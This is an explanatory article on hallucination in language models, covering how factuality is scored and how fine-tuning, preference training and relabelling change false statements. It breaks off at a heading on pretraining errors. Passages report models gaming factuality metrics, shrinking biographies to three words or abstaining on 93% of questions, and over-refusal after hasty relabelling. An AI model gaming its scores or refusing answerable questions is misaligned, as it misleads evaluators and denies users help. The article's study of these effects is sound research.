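# Reducing hallucination in language models through better training and limits on output length

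## What counts as a hallucination, and how is a remedy scored?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on such models. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and researchers call a false or unsupported statement a hallucination when a model presents it as fact. Developers can make hallucinations rarer in two broad ways, by changing the model's training or by limiting how much text it produces. Judging either remedy requires some knowledge of how training works and more of how researchers score answers, because several popular scores rise when a model produces less text.

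Models read and write text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words; an unusual surname may take four or five. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable, without checking whether the text is true. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, reports that this body of text contains trillions of tokens gathered automatically from the web, including fabrications and outdated pages.

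Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Preference pairs usually date from before the training run. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that these pairs may resemble the model's own answers less and less as the model changes. Reinforcement learning instead scores new answers throughout training, but it also amplifies whatever the scoring rule counts, so a flaw in the rule can give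 the model a bad habit.

### Errors against the world and errors against a document

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was. The model names Queen Urraca of Castile, but the right answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. In another, the user pastes in a few sentences about playing basketball with a friend called Hill and asks for a summary, which calls the friend Lucas. A reader can find the first mistake by checking a history book, but needs the pasted text to find the second.

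Mistakes about the world are the main danger in closed-book answering, where the model relies on what it learned in training. Mistakes about a supplied document occur in grounded answering, where the model is supposed to answer from that document. Zhang and colleagues add a third kind, self-contradiction, as when an answer about the commissioner of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and then switches to Stern, his predecessor. Labels vary. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for conflicts with a supplied document.

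In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with either the input ("intrinsic") or the training data ("extrinsic"). They treat falsehood as a separate problem. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 states in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, it is wrong, but they do not count this as a hallucination because the answer agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where, according to the document, they took place, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but counts as a hallucination because it conflicts with the document.

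The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A model that abstains when it is unsure, for example by saying "I don't know", hallucinates less without having learned anything. But the distinction is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Even Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Much of the work on remedies instead checks answers against outside evidence and counts anything the evidence doesn't support as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues explicitly adopt this standard, but acknowledge that it includes some harmless content, such as a model's idea for a research paper.

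### Short answers: correct, wrong or abstained

Short questions with one right answer are the easiest to score. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used test of this sort. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

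A language model compares each answer with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted (an abstention). An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, despite the hedge.

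The three grades are hard to combine into one number because different formulas can rank the same models differently. In the 2024 results, which are now out of date as a ranking of models, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and abstained on 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and abstained on 35.0%. If the hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly, Claude's was far lower, but it also gave fewer right answers. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, which is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the smaller number) of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted questions. GPT-4o leads on that measure, 38.4 to 35.0. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude leads, with −7.2 points per hundred questions against −22.6.

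The F-score can reward guesses that are probably wrong. It equals 2C/(N + A), where C is the number of right answers, N the number of questions and A the number attempted. One more guess therefore raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. For GPT-4o, that threshold was about 19%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a fix that subtracts p points for each wrong answer. At p = 9, an attempt raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

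Scoring only the attempted questions creates the opposite incentive, which is to abstain. Amatya and colleagues, who re-tested five training methods meant to reduce false statements, ran one developer's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted had risen from 2.00% to 5.71%, much as the developer had reported. But its abstention rate had also risen, from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

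The three grades also don't separate sensible abstention from over-refusal, which is abstaining on a question the model could have answered. Bang and colleagues distinguish the two with separate tests. The model should answer questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, which most models have seen in training, and abstain when asked about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong.

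### Long answers: split, search, judge

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of statements, and a single sentence may be half right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found true and false information mixed together in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. They therefore scored atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Their procedure still underlies most later methods:

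1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" becomes three claims: his nationality, his profession and his date of birth.
2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
3. A language model reads each claim beside the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.

An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported. Human raters can also check the claims, but in 2023 this cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography. The raters found that ChatGPT's factual precision was 58%. Min and colleagues' automatic version came within two percentage points of the human figures. This result applies to a model's average over many biographies, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, and not to single claims.

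FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, normally the page of the person in question, so it can mark true claims as unsupported. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty may correctly mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because the fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. Splitting a text into claims can also remove the context needed to check them. A reader can't verify "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it refers to.

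SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops claims that look irrelevant, and by default runs five Google searches for each remaining claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including statements that nobody could or would want to check. SAFE's extraction step produced the claim "3.2 is a number" and split one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those about real-world events and states, and leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. It uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns, then searches Google once per claim. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

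Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed BAFE in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* because they needed a reliable way to check claims in their experiments on answer length. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google search only for claims that fail the first check. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access rate 786 claims from biographies, and compared each method's results with the majority verdict.

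| Method | Evidence | Agreement with human raters | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 |
| VeriScore | Google, one search per claim | not tested | not tested | not tested |

BAFE's lead was measured by its own designers, and only on biographies. FActScore's agreement with the raters is low partly because it checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the raters could consult any source. Differences in evidence also complicate comparisons over time. GPT-4o's biographies scored above 90% under BAFE in 2025, well ahead of ChatGPT's 58% under FActScore, but BAFE accepts evidence that FActScore doesn't use.

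In a separate check of VeriScore, two authors from Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims by hand, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the claims and raters were different, and the two people agreed with each other on only 78%. Where they did agree, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So it wrongly marks a fair number of claims as "unsupported", and a hallucination rate (the share of claims that are false) computed from those labels will be too high.

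The choice of evidence matters at least as much as the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the factual precision of long biographies fell by about twenty points and the models' ranking changed. Comparing one model before and after a remedy is less affected by the choice of evidence than an absolute score is, provided that the evidence and the judge stay the same.

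Scoring speed is also a constraint. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that VeriScore takes roughly 60 model and search calls and 100 seconds to score each answer. They trained a faster substitute, partly so that such a score could serve as a training reward.

### Precision, recall and the choice of K

Suppose an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them. Factual precision is the share S/T. Precision takes no account of what the answer leaves out, so SAFE and VeriScore add a rough measure of recall. They fix a number K of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete, and combine the two:

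$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

Suppose answer A has 9 true claims out of 10, answer B has 34 out of 40, and the judge labels every claim correctly. A has higher precision, 0.90 to 0.85. At K = 30, A's recall is only 9/30 = 0.30, so its F1@K is 0.45. B has more than 30 true claims, so its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.92. At K = 8, both answers have full recall and A has the higher F1@K, 0.95 to 0.92. A remains ahead at K = 9, but B scores higher from K = 10 onwards.

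A precision score alone rewards saying less, because a single true sentence scores higher than a longer answer with any errors, whatever the reader needed. Min and colleagues warned about this when they introduced FActScore, and gave the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate line by line but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when one of their training runs shortened a model's biographies from an average of 274 words to 3. These had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but they averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, against 12.0. F1@K, which combines precision with recall, ranked the three-word biographies last, at about 0.04 against 0.37.

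The way scorers treat answers without checkable claims can hide or create such effects. On a set of general fact-seeking instructions, the same terse model had a precision of 0.10 when scorers counted those answers as zero and 0.78 when they excluded them. FActScore excludes abstentions.

F1@K penalizes terse answers, but scores can change substantially with the choice of K, and papers choose it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across the answers of all the models they compare, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, and *FactAlign* (2024) fixes K at 100 and asks the models for as much detail as possible. Amatya and colleagues scored one set of biographies from the untrained model at 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. When they added one more model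 to their pool, the median rose from 20 to 23, and a statistically significant gain for one of the trained models disappeared. The recall formula also varies. Rajendhran and colleagues count all verifiable claims toward K, whether or not they are supported, so false claims can raise recall.

Even the standard formula penalizes false claims only lightly when an answer has fewer than K true claims. In that case it simplifies to 2S/(T + K), which has the same form as the SimpleQA F-score and can also reward guessing. For example, if answer A gains ten more claims, three true and seven false, its precision drops from 0.90 to 0.60, but its F1@30 rises from 0.45 to 0.48.

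VeriScore credits a supported claim even when it is padding that is irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the precision of the models that answered at length fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general instructions. They treat those drops as an upper limit, since the filter also removed many claims that their human raters considered relevant.

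Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the habits of other models are a poor guide to how many facts a good answer needs. They collect documents on the question, extract the facts, have a language model rate each for importance, and count how many of the important ones the answer contains. This comes much closer to measuring coverage, the share of the information a good answer should contain that the answer actually includes. On LongFact, a set of open-ended factual prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44.4% of the reference facts and GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6%, but Gemini made about 50% more claims and had a precision of 28.6%, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o-mini. A weakness of the method is that its results depend on which documents the search returns. It also treats an answer as a list of separate facts, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended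 Generation* (2026) objects that such a list cannot express how the facts are ordered or grouped.

The easiest safeguard, which predates all of these refinements, is to report the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside factual precision. Min and colleagues recommended this in 2023, and Amatya and colleagues ask for the same in 2026. With these figures, a reader can see that B offers 25 more true claims than A and five more false ones, and can decide whether that is a good trade for the intended use.

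## How do fine-tuning examples and preference pairs change the number of false statements?

Suppose an example answer in supervised fine-tuning places a town called Benedict in Hubbard County, but the model learned nothing about Benedict in pretraining. The developer intends to teach the model this fact, but it may instead learn to name a plausible county whenever someone asks where a town is. Training on accurate answers could therefore make a model less accurate. Researchers had suspected this for some years, and several groups tested it in 2024.

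### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts a model knew. They asked PaLM 2-S, the middle size of a model family that Google released in 2023, short questions about people, places and works. They put each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples before the question. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in total. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the 170 was right.

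They sorted the known facts by how often the model's most probable answer was right. A fact was "highly known" if that answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if it was never right but a randomly sampled answer sometimes was. The capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) was maybe known, because the model sometimes answered Belmopan instead. About 36% of the facts were unknown. The "unknown" label seems reliable, since the fine-tuned models never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

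Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples, varying the share of unknown facts from 0 to 100%. No person or place in the test questions appeared in the training examples, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, but how much it fell depended heavily on how long training lasted. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which here took 5 to 10 passes through the data. At that point, the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every example, and the unknown ones lowered accuracy substantially, in proportion to their share.

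In a simple linear fit, test accuracy rose by about 0.7 percentage points when the model learned known examples amounting to a tenth of the training set, and fell by about 0.8 points when it learned the same number of unknown examples. The effect also appeared on types of question that were absent from training, such as who founded a company, but was less than half as large.

When the training set contained only unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy on highly known questions, which the model had reliably answered correctly, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With a training set of only "maybe known" facts, overall accuracy barely changed (43.6% to 43.2%). This set also gave better results than one of only highly known facts, which reached 40.5%, mainly because it improved the model's answers about other facts it knew less reliably. *Understanding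 Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) similarly reports that fine-tuning on well-known facts improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning on poorly stored ones made the model fail questions it could otherwise answer.

These drops in accuracy count as hallucinations because the fine-tuned model answered every question, so whenever it lost a correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model had forgotten the fact or still stored it but produced something else. They also tested only one model, and only on short answers. Sun and colleagues describe a possible mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They found that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of its answer become more probable in unrelated contexts too. A model that has just learned about Hubbard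 County would then be more likely to mention it where it does not belong.

Early stopping is a simple remedy, but when a developer fine-tunes on many tasks at once, each may have a different best stopping point. The developer can instead filter out the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that models trained on filtered sets lost very little accuracy even after 50 passes. They add that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, applied the same lesson by keeping fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

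### Where the wrong answers come from

Counting wrong answers doesn't explain why a model gives one wrong answer rather than another. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose an explanation. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model's output differs from the target. If the model has no knowledge that would help with an example, it can still reduce the loss by giving whatever response does best on average across all the examples of that kind. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and write it as

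$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The quantity being minimised does not depend on the individual question, so the best guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would also give this guess for new unfamiliar questions.

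A multiple-choice experiment tested the prediction on two copies of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with seven billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a different training set. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while in the second they were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

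Kang and colleagues came closer to a remedy in an experiment with short trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead abstained more as questions became less familiar. When they scattered the same number of "I don't know" answers across the training set at random, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So the number of "I don't know" answers in the training data matters less than which questions have them.

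Kang and colleagues attribute the problem to unfamiliar questions, but training PaLM 2-S for 50 passes over unknown facts also made it worse on facts it had known well. Prolonged training may do additional harm that the blind guess does not explain.

Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in reinforcement learning. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. They then applied the idea to biographies and to plot summaries of books and films. The reward came from a second model trained to predict factual scores, which was liable to overrate claims it could not judge. They therefore trained this reward model on answers written by Llama 2 7B, the same base model. Its answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores, so the reward model learned to give low scores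 when a subject was unfamiliar.

Factual precision in biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 64% with a more cautious reward model. For plots, it was 45%, 54% and 80%. The number of true claims stayed level or rose compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but answers about obscure subjects became vaguer. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the ordinary model described a yellow, furry dog that lives with a boy called Jimmy. The retrained model gave a nearly correct but less specific answer, calling it a series of short films featuring puppets.

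### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

If the targets of unfamiliar examples determine how a model responds to unfamiliar questions, a developer can change those responses by changing the targets. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already proposed this in *R-Tuning*, calling it refusal-aware tuning. They put each training question to the pretrained model and compare its answer with the reference. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. The main version keeps the right answer in both sets and adds "I am sure" after it in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set. A variant replaces the answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is not known". They then run ordinary supervised fine-tuning for a single pass over the data.

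Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters from the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families, both from 2023. Their datasets included ParaRel (short factual questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). They report how often the replacement variant answers and how accurate it is when it does. Gekhman and colleagues report the same two figures for a similar experiment. Half the facts in their training set were unknown to the model, and they replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Multiplying accuracy by answer rate gives the number of right answers per hundred questions, and the rest of the answers given are wrong.

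| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, short questions, early stopping | Ordinary | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| | Relabelled | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, topics seen in training | Ordinary | 66.5 | 33.5 | 0 |
| | Relabelled | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new topics | Ordinary | 41.8 | 58.2 | 0 |
| | Relabelled | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
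| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, topics seen in training | Ordinary | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| | Relabelled | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |

Relabelling removed most of the wrong answers in every case, but the number of right answers lost varied widely. On familiar ParaRel topics, LLaMA-13B gave 28 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, its score did not improve (33.1 before, 32.6 after), even though accuracy on attempted questions rose from 67% to 87%. On new topics, where the ordinary model was wrong more often than right, the score rose sharply, from −16.4 to 15.8. PaLM 2-S gave only 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones.

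The way the researchers sorted the questions probably explains part of the difference. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of the familiar ParaRel questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%, so the model was capable of answering many of the questions it first failed. But R-Tuning marks every failed question as uncertain, and the model trained on those labels answered only 44% of the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, called a fact unknown only after 170 failures. The models and questions also differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but a hasty test of what a model knows can clearly lead to over-refusal. A later section discusses the downsides of over-refusal.

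In the main version of R-Tuning, the model gives its answer and then states whether it is sure, so no answers are discarded. Zhang, Diao and colleagues score it by average precision, which is high when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On new ParaRel topics, average precision was higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning for LLaMA-13B (77.3% against 64.1%) but lower for LLaMA-7B (74.6% against 78.1%). On familiar ParaRel topics, the gain was less than half a point for every model.

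Both versions learned to decline questions that have no answer. One test used questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo. LLaMA-13B declined 2% of these questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 98% after R-Tuning, although the ordinary model's prompt allowed it to refuse.

Questions can also be sorted without reference answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This method did better than the original sorting in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU.

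### Building preference pairs from fact-checked answers

"I don't know" can replace a one-word answer, but if three of the twenty claims in a biography are doubtful, someone would have to rewrite it without them. Kang and colleagues point out that collecting such rewrites is expensive. Preference training avoids the rewriting because the model produces several versions and an automatic scorer picks the better ones.

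Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, worked out a procedure that needs no human labels:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt. They used ten short biographies per person, or six answers per medical question.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into atomic claims.
3. Score each claim and average the scores. One version checks the claims against Wikipedia with FActScore, so the average is the answer's factual precision. The other uses no outside source. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a language model and takes the share of the most common one as the model's confidence.
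4. Form every possible pair of answers to the same prompt and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, leaving out ties.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs. Fact-checking happens only during training, so the finished model answers at its usual speed.

DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the model by minimising this loss:

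$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less probable training has made an answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

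When training begins, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.5, the input to σ becomes log 2, its output is 2/3, and the loss falls to 0.41. A smaller β would require a larger shift in probability for the same reduction, so β controls how far the model tends to drift from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as an implicit constraint, because the reference model limits the drift without a separate penalty term.

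The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The loss also doesn't measure whether either answer is true. The scorer decides which answer is $y_w$, and DPO then makes the model more likely to produce whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

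Tian and colleagues trained two 7B Llama models and tested them on questions about 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer.

| Model | Training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medical: true | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| | DPO, Wikipedia-scored pairs | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
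| | DPO, confidence-scored pairs | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| | DPO, Wikipedia-scored pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| | DPO, confidence-scored pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on Wikipedia-scored pairs reduced false claims and increased true ones in all four comparisons, a much better result than relabelling gives. Confidence-scored pairs cut false claims in biographies about as well but also removed some true ones, and on medical questions they left Llama 1 with slightly more false claims than before. The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. For that model, Wikipedia-scored pairs reduced false claims from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

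Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the pairs and to grade the results, which could have biased the scores, so they also had people check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. Factual precision by human count rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so the improvement was real. But the style of the answers got worse. GPT-4 rated the retrained Llama 1 as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

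### When better answers make a worse model

Tian and colleagues took both answers in each pair from a language model without access to documents. Training on answers from a more reliable source, such as a model that can look things up, does not necessarily work better. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. Access to retrieved documents raised the pretrained model's factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when the model was fine-tuned on those better biographies and then tested without documents, its precision was only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on its own, less accurate biographies.

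DPO made the problem worse. When the preferred answers were retrieved biographies and the rejected ones were the model's own, precision fell to 23.5% and the average biography contained 34.9 false claims, up from 22.0 in the pretrained model. When both biographies in each pair were the model's own, ranked by FActScore, precision was 41.6% and the average biography contained 20.7 false claims. This fits the explanation from Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues. The retrieved biographies contained many details the model could not recall, so it learned to include such details and had to invent them.

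Fine-tuning on human-written answers can also increase false statements. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with answers from volunteers. The fine-tuned model made 26.8 false claims per biography, compared with 13.5 for the pretrained model with five sample biographies in its prompt. Replacing all the human answers with the model's own reduced this to 20.6, but made the model slightly worse at following instructions.

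FLAME is a compromise between the two. The model first picks out the instructions that call for facts, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee" but not a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For factual instructions, Lin and colleagues train on answers that the pretrained model wrote when prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. For all others, they keep the human answers. In the DPO stage, they use ordinary preference pairs, which reward following the instruction well. For factual instructions, they add pairs made up of the most and least accurate of several answers, as judged by a retrieval-based checker.

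The table gives the results for biographies. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses to a set of general instructions over those of a model with standard training.

| Llama 2 70B | True claims | False claims | Factual precision | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with sample biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | not tested |
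| Fine-tuning on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| The same, then ordinary DPO (standard training) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | baseline |
| The same, then DPO on factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

FLAME produced 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more true ones per biography than standard training, without reducing general usefulness. It also produced fewer false claims and more true ones on two other sets of factual instructions. However, turning the pretrained model into an assistant with standard training had lowered precision by almost eleven points, and FLAME recovered only about half of that. Its biographies also contained more false claims than those of the model that had only imitated human answers.

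Training on factuality pairs alone cut false claims by about a third relative to standard training, but it also removed a fifth of the true claims, and the judge preferred the result only 41% of the time. These drawbacks show why Lin and colleagues wanted both kinds of pairs.

### Why the more factual answer is often the shorter one

All these factuality pairs rank answers by an average over claims, so they share factual precision's bias towards short answers. Suppose a model puts the facts it is surest of first, so that 90% of its first ten claims are true but only half of the next ten. An answer that stops after ten claims scores 0.90, while one that continues to twenty scores 0.70 despite containing five more true claims, so the short answer is marked as preferred. If thousands of pairs follow this pattern, length alone predicts the preferred answer well, and DPO can reduce its loss by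 making long answers less probable, even if the model gets no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Chance also favors short answers. If each claim has a 70% probability of being true, an answer with two claims gets a perfect score 49% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims almost never does. Short answers also come last more often, because both claims are false 9% of the time. But as long as most claims are true, a procedure that picks the best and worst of several answers will pick short ones as the best more often than as the worst.

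The results suggest that this bias is real but does not explain everything. With Wikipedia-scored pairs, Tian and colleagues' Llama 1 biographies shrank from 25.9 claims to 18.6, and the whole reduction came from false claims. Llama 2's grew from 17.4 to 19.1. Neither model seems to have merely learned to stop early. That explanation fits the results with confidence-scored pairs better, since both models fell to about 13.5 claims per biography and Llama 1 lost 23% of its true claims.

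Lin and colleagues measured answer length. When they applied DPO with only factuality pairs to the model trained to imitate human answers, its biographies became about 5% shorter, with 6% fewer true claims and 11% fewer false ones. Its answers to general factual instructions became 23% longer, yet false claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0 per answer and true claims rose slightly, so brevity cannot explain that improvement. On rare subjects, however, they found that the complete FLAME model avoided errors by giving less detail, much as Kang and colleagues' retrained model had.

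Ordinary preference pairs have the opposite bias. In Lin and colleagues' standard training, the grading model tended to favour long, detailed answers. DPO on those grades lengthened biographies by 22% and answers to factual instructions by 64%, and false claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. Mixing the two kinds of pairs partly offsets their biases. Lin and colleagues also discarded factuality pairs whose two answers differed greatly in how well they followed the instruction, which probably removed some pairs in which the preferred answer was more accurate because it contained very little information.

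Tian and colleagues had no such filter and kept every pair with unequal scores. Their models' answers did not become extremely short, but one training run by Amatya and colleagues in 2026 produced a model that wrote three-word biographies. A more direct safeguard is to pair only answers of similar length, as a later team at Meta did when it trained models to write long, accurate answers.

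## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to admit that it does not know?

Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's answers, so a developer has to decide how many points "I don't know" should earn. It usually earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist because of this kind of scoring, above all in the public tests on which developers compete. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a later version in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

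### Why pretraining produces errors

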